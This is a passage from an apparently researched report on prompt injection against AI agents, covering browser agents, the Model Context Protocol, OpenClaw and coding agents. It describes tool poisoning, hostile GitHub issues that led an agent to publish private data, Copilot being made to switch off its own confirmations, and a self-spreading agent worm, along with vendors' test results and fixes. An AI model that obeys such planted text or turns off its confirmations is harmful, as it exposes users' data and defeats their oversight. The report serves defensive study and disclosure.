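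Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. A user with the default settings would probably have faced a lower rate, because Anthropic recommended against autonomous mode. But the figure came from a fixed set of 123 cases, and a real attacker can write new ones.

The extension also had a more conventional flaw. Its code did not check whether a click was real. In July 2026 Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could fake a user's click and set off one of Claude's built-in tasks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security*. Claude would then read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar, and it did so silently if the user had switched on "Act without asking". The flaw was dangerous because Claude had access to these accounts.

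### ChatGPT Atlas

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent, which still worked in a remote browser (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). That October it released Atlas, a full web browser in which the agent could work alongside the user. OpenAI warned at launch that its efforts "don't eliminate every risk" and that people should monitor the agent. To Willison, the main defence seemed to be watching the agent constantly.

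Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the next day that the company had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and had set up a process for blocking new attacks quickly. OpenAI recommended "logged out mode," in which the agent worked without the user's accounts, for any task that didn't need them. Atlas also had a watch mode like Operator's.

Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, thought logged out mode was "very smart", since it removes the private data whatever the model does. He was less impressed by watch mode, which he tried on GitHub and on a banking site. On both, Atlas carried on after he had switched to another application. Futurism noted that supervising the agent would be tedious, since it took ten minutes to put three items in an Amazon basket.

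Stuckey's long-term goal was for people to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Another commentary with the same title as Willison's (2025) objects that this amounts to waiting for a much better model, when there is "a lot we can do today with engineering, not more training". Logged out mode is one such engineering measure, but people have to choose it.

### "Unlikely to ever be fully solved"

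Two months after the launch, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attack that the company itself had found. A user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across a hostile email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

A language model had devised the attack. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for injections that worked. The model could test an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the injection before finalizing it. It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed, and it could steer the agent through dozens of harmful steps. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI hoped that access to the agent's reasoning, which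 outsiders can't see, would help it find weaknesses before they did.

In the same post, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It wrote that the nature of the problem made deterministic guarantees difficult, and aimed to make attacks rarer and more expensive. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that this raised doubts about whether agents could ever operate safely across the open web.

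Schneier agrees with OpenAI's diagnosis. He calls prompt injection "a fundamental property of current LLM technology" and thinks a solution needs new basic science. The disagreement is over what to do in the meantime. OpenAI treats the risk as one a company can manage while selling the product, much as banks manage fraud. Willison still expects a motivated attacker to find any gap left in the defenses. Which of them is right depends a good deal on how large that gap is.

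### What the attack success rates measure

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their aim against a given system. The figures below come from the vendors' own announcements and from coverage of their system cards in VentureBeat, The Decoder and TechRepublic (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*).

| Published | System | Who published the test, and how it worked | Attacks that succeeded |
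|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI; 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions | 62% without safeguards, 23% for the final model |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Anthropic; 123 cases | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with them |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 in Chrome | Anthropic; an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with safeguards |
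| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer | Anthropic; one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer | Anthropic; up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, on a general benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan; 15 attempts | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 in a browser | Anthropic; 129 scenarios | 0% |
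| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI; attacks hidden in content that agents read | 2.94% to 3.77%, depending on the version |
| 2026, after Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 in Chrome | Anthropic; stronger attacks from professional testers | 3.8% for the model alone, 0% with safeguards |

The models have clearly improved, but the last column cannot be read as a single trend, because the tests differ in their attacks, settings and number of attempts, and nearly all come from the company selling the product. Neither the Operator card nor the announcement of the Chrome pilot gives the number of attempts.

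Opus 4.6 resisted more than four in five attacks when the attacker had one try, but barely one in five when the attacker had 200. The safeguards helped, but more than half of the attacks still eventually succeeded. The setting also mattered, since the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment.

Anthropic's 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attacks that worked. If each attack had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so the true chance could be well below 76%, though it would still be much higher than 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune.

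Weak tests can also make a defence look strong. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

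Anthropic later saw a milder version of this in its own product. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that newer models had reduced the failure rate on its original browser test to 0%, so the company retired the test and commissioned stronger attacks. Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time on the new test, compared with the 1.4% Anthropic had reported that autumn for the same model with its new safeguards. Anthropic also changed how it ran and graded the tests, so the stronger attacks may not account for the whole difference, but the earlier figure had made the product look safer against a skilled attacker than it was.

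The newer results are much better even on the harder test. With all safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, another 2026 model. Anthropic judged those successes to be of low severity. Although earlier figures turned out to be flattering, these are evidence that prompt injection against a current model is difficult for attackers of the kind Anthropic hired. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same is true of these attack tests.

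### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for business, education and healthcare customers on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a deterministic control that switches off features an attacker could use to send data out. This approach differs from the training and monitoring used in Atlas.

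In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can't show images in its answers, run its research tool, use live connections to other services or download files. It can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has stored, so that no request reaches an attacker's server. Agent Mode is also turned off, which means that OpenAI's strongest protection for a browser agent is to disable it.

Hostile text can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file. Business administrators may also allow particular apps and actions that some work depends on, and each exception could reopen a route for data to leave.

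OpenAI made the mode optional because it removes features. The company says most users don't need it and intended it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. *OpenAI Help* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stuckey as saying the mode was "not meant for everyone" but was worth the loss of features for people at higher risk.

This reasoning works best for targeted attacks, since few criminals would spend weeks on the inbox of someone with nothing unusual to steal. It works less well for an attack like the one on Comet, which would have affected anyone who asked it to summarize the Reddit page that carried the attack. But turning Lockdown Mode on for everybody would remove much of what people use ChatGPT for, and many would presumably turn it off.

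At the same time, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for features such as internet access in its programming agent, Codex. It said the industry's safeguards did not yet fully address the risks of some of these features, and that users should be able to decide whether to accept those risks. It plans to remove each label once it considers the risk sufficiently reduced.

### Candour and the user's burden

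Much of this record looks candid. Anthropic voluntarily published an unflattering 11.2% attack success rate and described how its own agent had deleted a user's email. OpenAI publicised the resignation letter. Rehberger, who has little patience with vendors, credited both companies with describing the threat accurately. Customers in 2025 could learn far more about the dangers of a browser agent than Bing Chat users could learn about the dangers of that product in 2023.

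Willison argues that the same warnings shift responsibility to users. He says that asking people to judge when a logged-in agent is safe places "an unfair burden" on almost any user. Someone who follows OpenAI's advice has to decide whether a site is trustworthy, phrase requests narrowly and check each confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcements that users may never see the hostile instructions.

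Both readings can be true of the same warning, so the default settings are more informative than the wording. OpenAI made Operator refuse bank transactions, and Anthropic blocked its Chrome agent from financial sites. Both companies accepted a less useful product to protect users without requiring them to do anything. Logged out mode and Lockdown Mode offer stronger protection, but only to people who know about the risk and are willing to give something up. On that evidence, the warnings were honest, but they left users with a large share of the risk.

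When Anthropic made Claude in Chrome available to all paying customers in 2026, it stopped requiring users to approve every action. A classifier now compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match, which is close to what Chaikin and Sahib had recommended. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves. The change relieves them of a task they were badly placed to do, but it also removes a human check on the basis of Anthropic's tests. The classifier uses the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code. Willison reports that in August 2026 Rehberger bypassed auto mode in about 80% of his attempts.

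## The Model Context Protocol and OpenClaw

Researchers warned about both the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and OpenClaw, but it was often unclear who was supposed to act. MCP is a published standard for connecting models to tools, and anyone may build it into a product. OpenClaw is an agent that people download and run with their own settings. Perplexity could patch Comet for all its users, and OpenAI could remove a plugin from its store, but no company had that power over MCP or OpenClaw.

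### How MCP works

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Developers had been writing a separate connection for each data source they wanted an AI product to reach. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a single standard, so that a company could write one connector for its service and any compatible product could use it. Anthropic supplied the first few connectors, including ones for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools later adopted the standard, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026.

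A connector is called a server, even if it is a small program on the user's computer. The AI product, such as Claude's desktop app, is the host, and it contains a client that exchanges messages with each server. The server sends the client a list of its tools and describes each one in ordinary language. The host adds these descriptions to the model's input, and the usual tool-call loop follows.

Whoever runs an MCP server can write text that the model reads before the user asks for anything. Developers of ChatGPT plugins could do the same, but OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them, while an MCP user can install a server from anywhere on the internet.

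### The duties left to implementers

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) describes tools as "arbitrary code execution" and calls for caution in using them. Hosts must get the user's explicit consent before using any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. But MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so the specification leaves consent screens and access controls to developers.

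These duties are weaker than they look. The specification follows a common convention in technical standards, under which "must" is formally binding only in capital letters. The consent rule uses a lowercase "must", and the guideline on building consent screens uses "SHOULD", which makes it a recommendation, so a product that calls tools without asking anyone can still claim to follow the standard.

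Authorisation, the step in which a server checks that a client may use an account, is also optional. Many products leave out identity checks entirely, according to the US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Some of this freedom can be justified, because a protocol governs the messages between programs and cannot control what a product displays, and a company connecting its own software to its own database may not want a prompt for every query. But it also meant that thousands of developers had to get security right separately.

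### Malicious tool descriptions

On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published *MCP Security Notification*, which described an attack it called tool poisoning. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer connected Cursor, a popular programming agent, to a server offering a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read a settings file and a private login key on the user's computer, then pass them to the tool in an extra input field. Cursor followed these instructions when the user asked it to add two numbers.

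Cursor asked the user to approve the call. But its dialog showed only a simplified summary, and the key remained hidden even in the expanded view, so a careful user would have had no reason to refuse.

In a second experiment, Cursor was also connected to a trusted server for sending email. The adding tool's description now included the claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a different address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, it sent the message to the attacker without mentioning the change. Cursor never had to use the adding tool, so the record of its actions would have shown only a trusted email tool, apparently working normally.

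A server could also show the user a harmless description, then replace it after the user approved it. Invariant soon demonstrated this with WhatsApp. The NSA's guide describes a version in which the malicious server changed its description after its second use, then made the agent hand over messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

Invariant argued that MCP placed too much trust in tool descriptions. The specification does treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But a model can't use a tool without reading what it is for, so the host has to give it the untrusted text, and the rule doesn't cover how to do so safely.

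Invariant recommended that products show users the full descriptions, store a digital fingerprint of each approved description so they can reject altered ones, and limit data flow between servers. The fingerprint is a deterministic control that requires fairly few resources. Invariant had a commercial interest in the subject. Ten days later it launched a scanner for malicious descriptions, which it announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). But it had published enough detail for others to repeat its experiments.

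### The GitHub connector

On 26 May 2025, Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which described an attack that was harder to blame on a bad download because every tool in it was genuine. The user had connected Claude to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. He had a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, or bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent.

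When the user asked Claude Opus 4, then very new, to look at the open issues, it read the hostile one and fetched information from the private repositories. It then published that information in a proposed change to the game, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and his salary. In a post also called *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison identified the lethal trifecta in this attack, in which a single connector supplied all three parts.

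Claude's desktop app asked users to approve each tool call by default. Invariant wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though it gave no figures. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that the vulnerability had no obvious fix.

Invariant argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server, which had carried out valid requests from an authorised user's agent. The NSA later emphasised permissions more, because users gave the connector access to all their repositories at once. The two explanations are compatible, and Invariant itself suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session. This deterministic rule would have stopped the attack whatever the model did, but it would also have stopped programmers from using the agent to reuse code from one project in another.

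In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began checking for passwords, keys and similar secrets in MCP tool calls that involved public repositories. It presented this as a protection against prompt injection and made it free for all customers. The check closes a common route for stealing credentials, but it would not have caught the salary and the plan to move house that were leaked in Invariant's demonstration. GitHub also offers a read-only mode that would have prevented the agent from publishing anything, and about 17% of users turn it on.

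### What the revisions changed

MCP's maintainers revised the specification four times between March 2025 and July 2026. Much of their security work went into authorisation. The first of these revisions, dated 26 March (Model Context Protocol, 2025), added a framework based on OAuth, the login standard that ChatGPT plugins had used. It came out six days before Invariant's first warning, so it was not a response to that warning.

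The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) addressed a danger from malicious servers. After a user logs in, the client receives an access token, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use the account. A malicious server that obtained a token meant for another service might be able to use it there. The revision required clients to specify which server a token was for, so that other servers could reject it. The maintainers also published a page of security advice. Parecki (2025), a specialist in OAuth, noted that MCP servers no longer had to handle logins themselves, because a dedicated authorisation server would.

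In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol gained a way for products to request further permissions as they needed them, which could reduce the blanket access behind the GitHub leak. The revision of 28 July 2026 bars clients from reusing their credentials with a different authorisation server and requires them to check the issuer's name when a login response includes it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six such refinements and notes that they all apply established OAuth practice. Tigera, which sells security software, calls all six worthwhile in *MCP's Auth Hardening* but says the specification still doesn't cover an agent's identity, approval of individual requests or audit records.

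These improvements would not have prevented Invariant's email attack, because Cursor had permission to send email and sent it through the right server. Authorisation establishes that a request comes from a product the user has connected, but not that the user wanted the request. Zapier's plugin for ChatGPT had the same weakness.

Tool annotations, also introduced in March 2025, came closer to addressing the problem. They are labels that a server can attach to a tool to describe its behavior, such as whether it is read-only or can destroy data. A host might then skip the confirmation for a tool marked read-only. While the proposal was under discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a host could make of a label it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling the labels hints and letting each host decide how much weight to give them.

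A year later the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) described the limits of these labels. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete the user's files. Labels do not make a model better at resisting hostile text. The danger also depends on which tools a user combines, so nobody can judge it from one server alone. The maintainers advised developers to rely on deterministic controls when they need a guarantee.

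GitHub and OpenAI had drafted labels for trust and sensitivity after running into gaps when they used MCP in their own products. A host could use such labels to detect that an agent had read untrusted text, then require approval before the agent sent anything out. The maintainers' list of changes for July 2026 doesn't include the labels. A separate MCP working group is developing interceptors, which would enforce security decisions while an agent is running.

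| Warning from Invariant | Remedy it proposed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's description contains hidden instructions | Show users the full text | Each host decides what to display |
| A server changes a description after approval | Reject descriptions that don't match the approved version | The NSA found in May that servers could often change without new approval |
| One server alters how the agent uses another | Limit the movement of data between servers | Labels that would help a host do this were in draft in March |
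| A trusted tool fetches hostile text | Allow one repository per session | Products can request narrower permissions, but hosts are free to combine tools |

The maintainers had a practical reason to work on authorisation first, since OAuth was mature and specialists already knew which checks were missing. Nobody had an equally well-tested way to stop one passage in a model's input from affecting how the model treats another. Their users were also divided. Developers of autonomous agents considered confirmations a nuisance and preferred sandboxes, while large organisations wanted more labels than MCP had.

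### The command that Anthropic would not restrict

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation to give the standard what the protocol's blog called "vendor-neutral governance". Researchers still took their complaints to Anthropic. In April 2026 OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described a weakness in the official software kits that many developers use to build MCP products.

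A host starts a local MCP server by running a command stored in its settings. OX found that the kits would run whatever command they received. If a product let outsiders influence those settings, an attacker could run programs on the computer hosting it. OX did this on six live services. In Windsurf, a programming tool, hostile text could trigger such a command without any action by the user.

OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to restrict the commands, for example with an allow-list in the kits. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and saying developers were responsible for checking what they passed to the kits. OX then sent individual projects more than 30 reports of the problem. Three of the ten affected products it listed had a patch when it published its findings.

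Anthropic had a point, since this part of MCP is meant to start programs, and developers who let strangers choose the program have made their own mistake. An allow-list might not have stopped attackers either. Upsonic, one of the products on OX's list, already had one, and OX got around it by adding extra instructions to a permitted command. But a safer default in the kits would have protected many developers who never thought about the risk, whereas OX had to persuade them one project at a time. OX estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable, but it sells products that detect the flaw, so the figure deserves some caution.

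OX also got a malicious test entry into nine of eleven online directories of MCP servers. Advice to install only trusted servers is hard to follow when the directories do so little to check their entries.

The NSA, which has no product to sell, reached a similar overall judgment in a guide published the following month. The agency wrote that MCP's spread had "outpaced the development of its security model" and that the specification left too much open to interpretation. It advised organisations to choose connectors that are still maintained, review their code strictly, and separate sensitive data from the systems that process it. This is sound advice for a bank or ministry with a security department, but it is much less helpful to someone who has connected an assistant to a personal inbox.

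### OpenClaw

Many people were doing just that by early 2026. OpenClaw, a personal agent created by the developer Peter Steinberger, has broad access to its owner's accounts, and owners can instruct it through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. When the project was two months old, more than 114,000 GitHub users had starred it, which is roughly like bookmarking it. OpenClaw has the whole lethal trifecta. Because owners set it up themselves, its safety depends heavily on their choices, including which model it runs on.

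Researchers warned about malicious add-ons, link previews, and OpenClaw installations that outsiders could reach over the internet. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, give the agent instructions for particular tasks, and people share them on a site called ClawHub. A malicious skill has the same advantage as a malicious tool description, because the owner installs it and expects the agent to follow it. In a Hacker News discussion, one commenter guessed that stealing a secret from an OpenClaw agent by email was "magnitudes more complicated" than publishing a skill that makes the agent mine cryptocurrency for someone else. The guess is plausible because the author of a skill doesn't have to trick the agent into treating a stranger's text as an instruction.

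A more specific warning concerned link previews, which can leak data as soon as an agent posts a link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw's default Telegram settings exposed it to this leak. Owners could prevent the leak by adding one line to a settings file. PromptArmor published the line and a website where people could test their own agents.

The fix was deterministic, and its only drawback was the loss of previews. But it protected only the owners who heard about it and edited the file, so it belongs under "left to the user". PromptArmor thought the responsibility was shared. It wanted messaging services to let developers turn off previews for particular chats, and agent developers to use that option or offer it to their users.

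Large vendors have since entered the same market, including Google with its agent Gemini Spark. A company that runs an agent as a service can change an unsafe default for all its customers at once, whereas a changed default in OpenClaw reaches each owner only when they install the new version.

### The email challenge

The most encouraging evidence about OpenClaw is Irarrázaval's public challenge, in which about 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret. He gave an OpenClaw agent called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, then posted the address on Hacker News. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that Fiu had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders after three days. Some senders posed as administrators, auditors, or Fiu itself writing from the future. Others wrote in French, Spanish or Italian, and one sent 20 variations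 in four minutes.

Fiu's defences consisted of about 15 lines of instructions, including orders never to reveal the file or run commands in response to an email. Posting on Hacker News as cuchoi (2026), Irarrázaval explained that Fiu could send email but had been told not to without his approval. This makes the result more impressive, because no allow-list or sandbox protected the secret, and its safety depended on the model following its owner's instructions over the attackers'.

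If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 6,000 failures would put that chance below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But many of the attempts were crude and many resembled one another, so this limit doesn't apply to a skilled attacker's next email.

Fiu also had more reason than an ordinary assistant to suspect an attack. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". It began skipping messages that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An ordinary assistant might see one hostile email among hundreds of genuine ones, many of which its owner wants it to act on. Fiu had almost no genuine work to do, so the challenge couldn't test whether an agent this wary would still be useful.

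Fiu did not reply to everyone because that would have cost too much, so attackers had little to learn from. Willison (2026) reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that the challenge still cost about $500 in model use. Irarrázaval thought that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once.

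The model matters too. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Irarrázaval suspected this was why nobody succeeded. Yet attacks on the same model succeeded much more often in Anthropic's own computer-use tests, where the attackers were better prepared and a model browsing websites has to act on much of what it reads. The challenge is good evidence that a strong model with plain instructions can resist many mostly amateur attackers sending single emails, but weak evidence about an OpenClaw agent that runs on a cheaper model, installs skills from ClawHub and answers its owner's mail.

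## Coding agents: from human approval to automatic approval

### LangChain and Auto-GPT

OpenClaw's owners let an agent run commands on their computers, and programmers had been experimenting with much the same thing since 2023. LangChain, a free software library released in October 2022, gave them ready-made parts for building applications on language models. One part answered arithmetic questions by having the model write a short Python program, which LangChain then ran. Nothing limited the program to arithmetic, so anyone who could influence the question could try to run their own code. Users reported this on the project's GitHub page in early 2023, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2023-29374 in April.

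LangChain's maintainers replaced the calculator's Python interpreter with a library that evaluates only mathematical expressions. This deterministic control took almost nothing away from users, because a calculator doesn't need the rest of Python. Other parts of LangChain existed to run whatever program the model wrote, so restricting them as tightly would have defeated their purpose. In July 2023 the maintainers began moving those parts into a separate package labelled experimental, which left each developer to decide whether to use them.

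Auto-GPT, released in March 2023, was one of the first popular agents. It could browse the web, write files and run code. By default it asked the user to approve each command, but a "continuous mode" ran commands without asking. That summer the security company Positive Security showed that text on a web page could lead Auto-GPT to run an attacker's code. The text could also imitate Auto-GPT's own messages, so a user might approve a command after reading a false description of it. The container meant to isolate Auto-GPT was also insecure, because the agent could rewrite the file that configured it.

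Auto-GPT's maintainers fixed these flaws in version 0.4.3. Later coding agents had very similar ones.

### Why a coding agent has the whole trifecta

A coding agent uses the usual tool-call loop, with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands in a terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot can work on the programmer's own machine. Others, such as Devin and Google's Jules, run on a vendor's servers.

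A coding agent normally has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It has access to private data, including the source code and the passwords and access keys that programmers often keep in settings files alongside the code. It reads untrusted text in bug reports, online documentation and the third-party packages that most projects depend on. It can also send data out through the terminal, because many ordinary commands can contact another computer.

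Removing one part is harder for a coding agent than for an email assistant, which can still summarise an inbox if it can't send anything. A coding agent that can't run commands can't test its work, and one with no internet access can't install the packages a project needs. Besides stealing data, an attacker who controls the terminal can install a program that keeps running after the agent has finished.

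### Asking before each command

The standard safeguard in 2024 and 2025 was user confirmation. By default, Claude Code asked before every file write and terminal command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In practice, a short allow-list exempted commands that Anthropic considered harmless, such as one that displays the user's name.

Researchers had long doubted that people could do the job of reviewing an agent's requests. Greshake and colleagues raised the problem in 2023, and Invariant Labs warned in May 2025 about users who stopped watching, but neither had measured how often people approved requests without reading them. Vendors still kept adding confirmations, partly because this was the quickest way to respond to a new report.

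### The disclosures of August 2025

Rehberger published a post almost every day in August 2025 about flaws in AI agents, most of them coding agents. In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he explained that he wanted to raise awareness and encourage unresponsive vendors to act. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts covering more than a dozen products.

Rehberger called the common pattern the "AI Kill Chain". In this pattern, hostile text hijacks the model, the model becomes a confused deputy, and the software carries out a tool call without human approval. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) emphasised the last step because human approval was supposed to prevent it.

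Several attacks got around the confirmation without fooling the user. Claude Code asked before running the usual command for contacting a website, but its allow-list included a few network-diagnostic commands that could also send out small amounts of data. GitHub Copilot could write to a project's files without asking the user, including the settings file that determined whether it had to ask. Hostile text could therefore make Copilot switch off its confirmations and then run any command. Rehberger found the same kind of flaw in Amp and in Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

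The dates below come from Rehberger's posts, his conference slides, AWS and press coverage.

| Product | Private report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May 2025 | Fixed by 6 June |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July 2025 | Fixed on 17 July; public advisory in October |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 June 2025 | Fixed on 12 August |
| Amp | Before August 2025 | Fixed by the time Rehberger published |
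| Kiro | Before August 2025 | Confirmation added on 1 August, but only in "Supervised" mode |
| Devin | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then no answer about a fix for over 120 days |
| Cline | 29 May 2025 | No fix after more than 90 days |
| Google Jules | 26 May 2025 | Not mitigated when Rehberger published on 15 August |

Anthropic and AWS fixed the flaws in the first two rows in less than two weeks. Rehberger (2025) notes in *Agentic ProbLLMs* that Anthropic rated the Claude Code flaw as high severity. Microsoft took about six weeks to fix the Copilot flaw and told Rehberger that it was already tracking the problem, according to Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability*. These fixes were much faster than the one for EchoLeak, which had taken Microsoft five months.

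Microsoft's fix stopped agents from changing security settings without the user's approval. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes three similar updates, each of which made the software ask a person before taking actions it had previously taken without asking. These changes closed the reported attack routes, but they also gave programmers more requests to read, so the protection depended even more on their attention.

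Willison thought that fixing most of the unfixed flaws would have made the product much less useful. That fits Devin, which Cognition sells as an agent that works unsupervised. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* shows an attack on Devin after a user had only asked it, through Slack, to research a website. Requiring the user to approve every command would have defeated the purpose of delegating the task.

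The need to keep coding agents useful doesn't explain Cline's and Google's inaction. Cline leaked data by loading images from outside addresses, a problem Microsoft had already solved in its own chatbots. Google's agent, Jules, followed instructions written in characters that a model can read but the screen doesn't display. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says that Google accepted a report about this weakness in its models in February 2024, when the models were less able to exploit it. Google released Jules for general use without a fix. Amp had fixed a similar flaw by August 2025, so a coding agent could evidently be fixed and remain useful. In December, Rehberger found that Google had still not addressed the weakness in its newest model, Gemini 3.

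Anthropic had earlier rejected Rehberger's report of his 2024 takeover of Claude's computer use, closing it as "Informative" because the company's disclaimer already highlighted the risk. The Claude Code report went much better, probably because it identified a specific allow-list mistake that engineers could correct.

Rehberger ended the month with AgentHopper, an experimental virus that spread from one code repository to another through flaws in four coding agents. He restricted it to demonstration repositories and required his approval before it spread. Greshake and colleagues had predicted this kind of self-spreading attack for email, and Rehberger applied the idea to real coding products.

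In December, The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 further flaws in AI coding tools, many of which let attackers use an editor's legitimate features to leak data or run commands. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a later conference paper on Rehberger's August findings, warned of a "normalization of deviance", in which an industry grows used to an unsafe practice because it hasn't yet caused a disaster. The paper also criticised vendors for shifting responsibility to users.

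### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline, whose website claimed more than two million downloads, appeared not to be reading the security reports that Rehberger sent through its private channel in May 2025. After 35 days, someone opened a public issue to say so. Cline's maintainers closed it the same day, and Rehberger heard nothing further about a fix, according to Embrace The Red's *Cline*. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) describes a separate leak that the security company reported that August. It involved a command that Cline treated as safe to run without approval, much like the flaw Anthropic had fixed in June.

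On 1 January 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan privately reported a more dangerous problem. Cline was using an AI agent to sort bug reports on its GitHub page. Anyone could file a report, and the automated system around the agent had broader access than it needed, so a hostile report could make the system run an attacker's code. Khan says he wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February. He received no reply and published his findings on 9 February.

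Eight days later, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program. OSV (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, says the attacker added a single instruction, which installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. The rest of the program was unchanged. According to Plushcap's summary of Cline's post-mortem, the company traced the breach to the flaw in its bug-sorting system.

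Cline withdrew the release after about eight hours. By then it had roughly 4,000 downloads, according to the security company Rescana. Automated systems probably made some of those downloads, so fewer people may have been affected. OpenClaw isn't malicious software, and the incident seems to have done little damage, but the attacker could have installed something far more harmful the same way.

The victims had only installed an update. The prompt injection had happened earlier, inside Cline's own systems, so no confirmation step in the product could have protected them.

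Khan's publication may have alerted the attacker, who struck soon afterwards. Staying silent would also have been risky, since anyone who noticed the flaw could exploit it and Cline had given no sign that it would fix it. Cline could have avoided the dilemma by answering one of Khan's four messages in the preceding five weeks.

### Approval fatigue

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the change to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many. Users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

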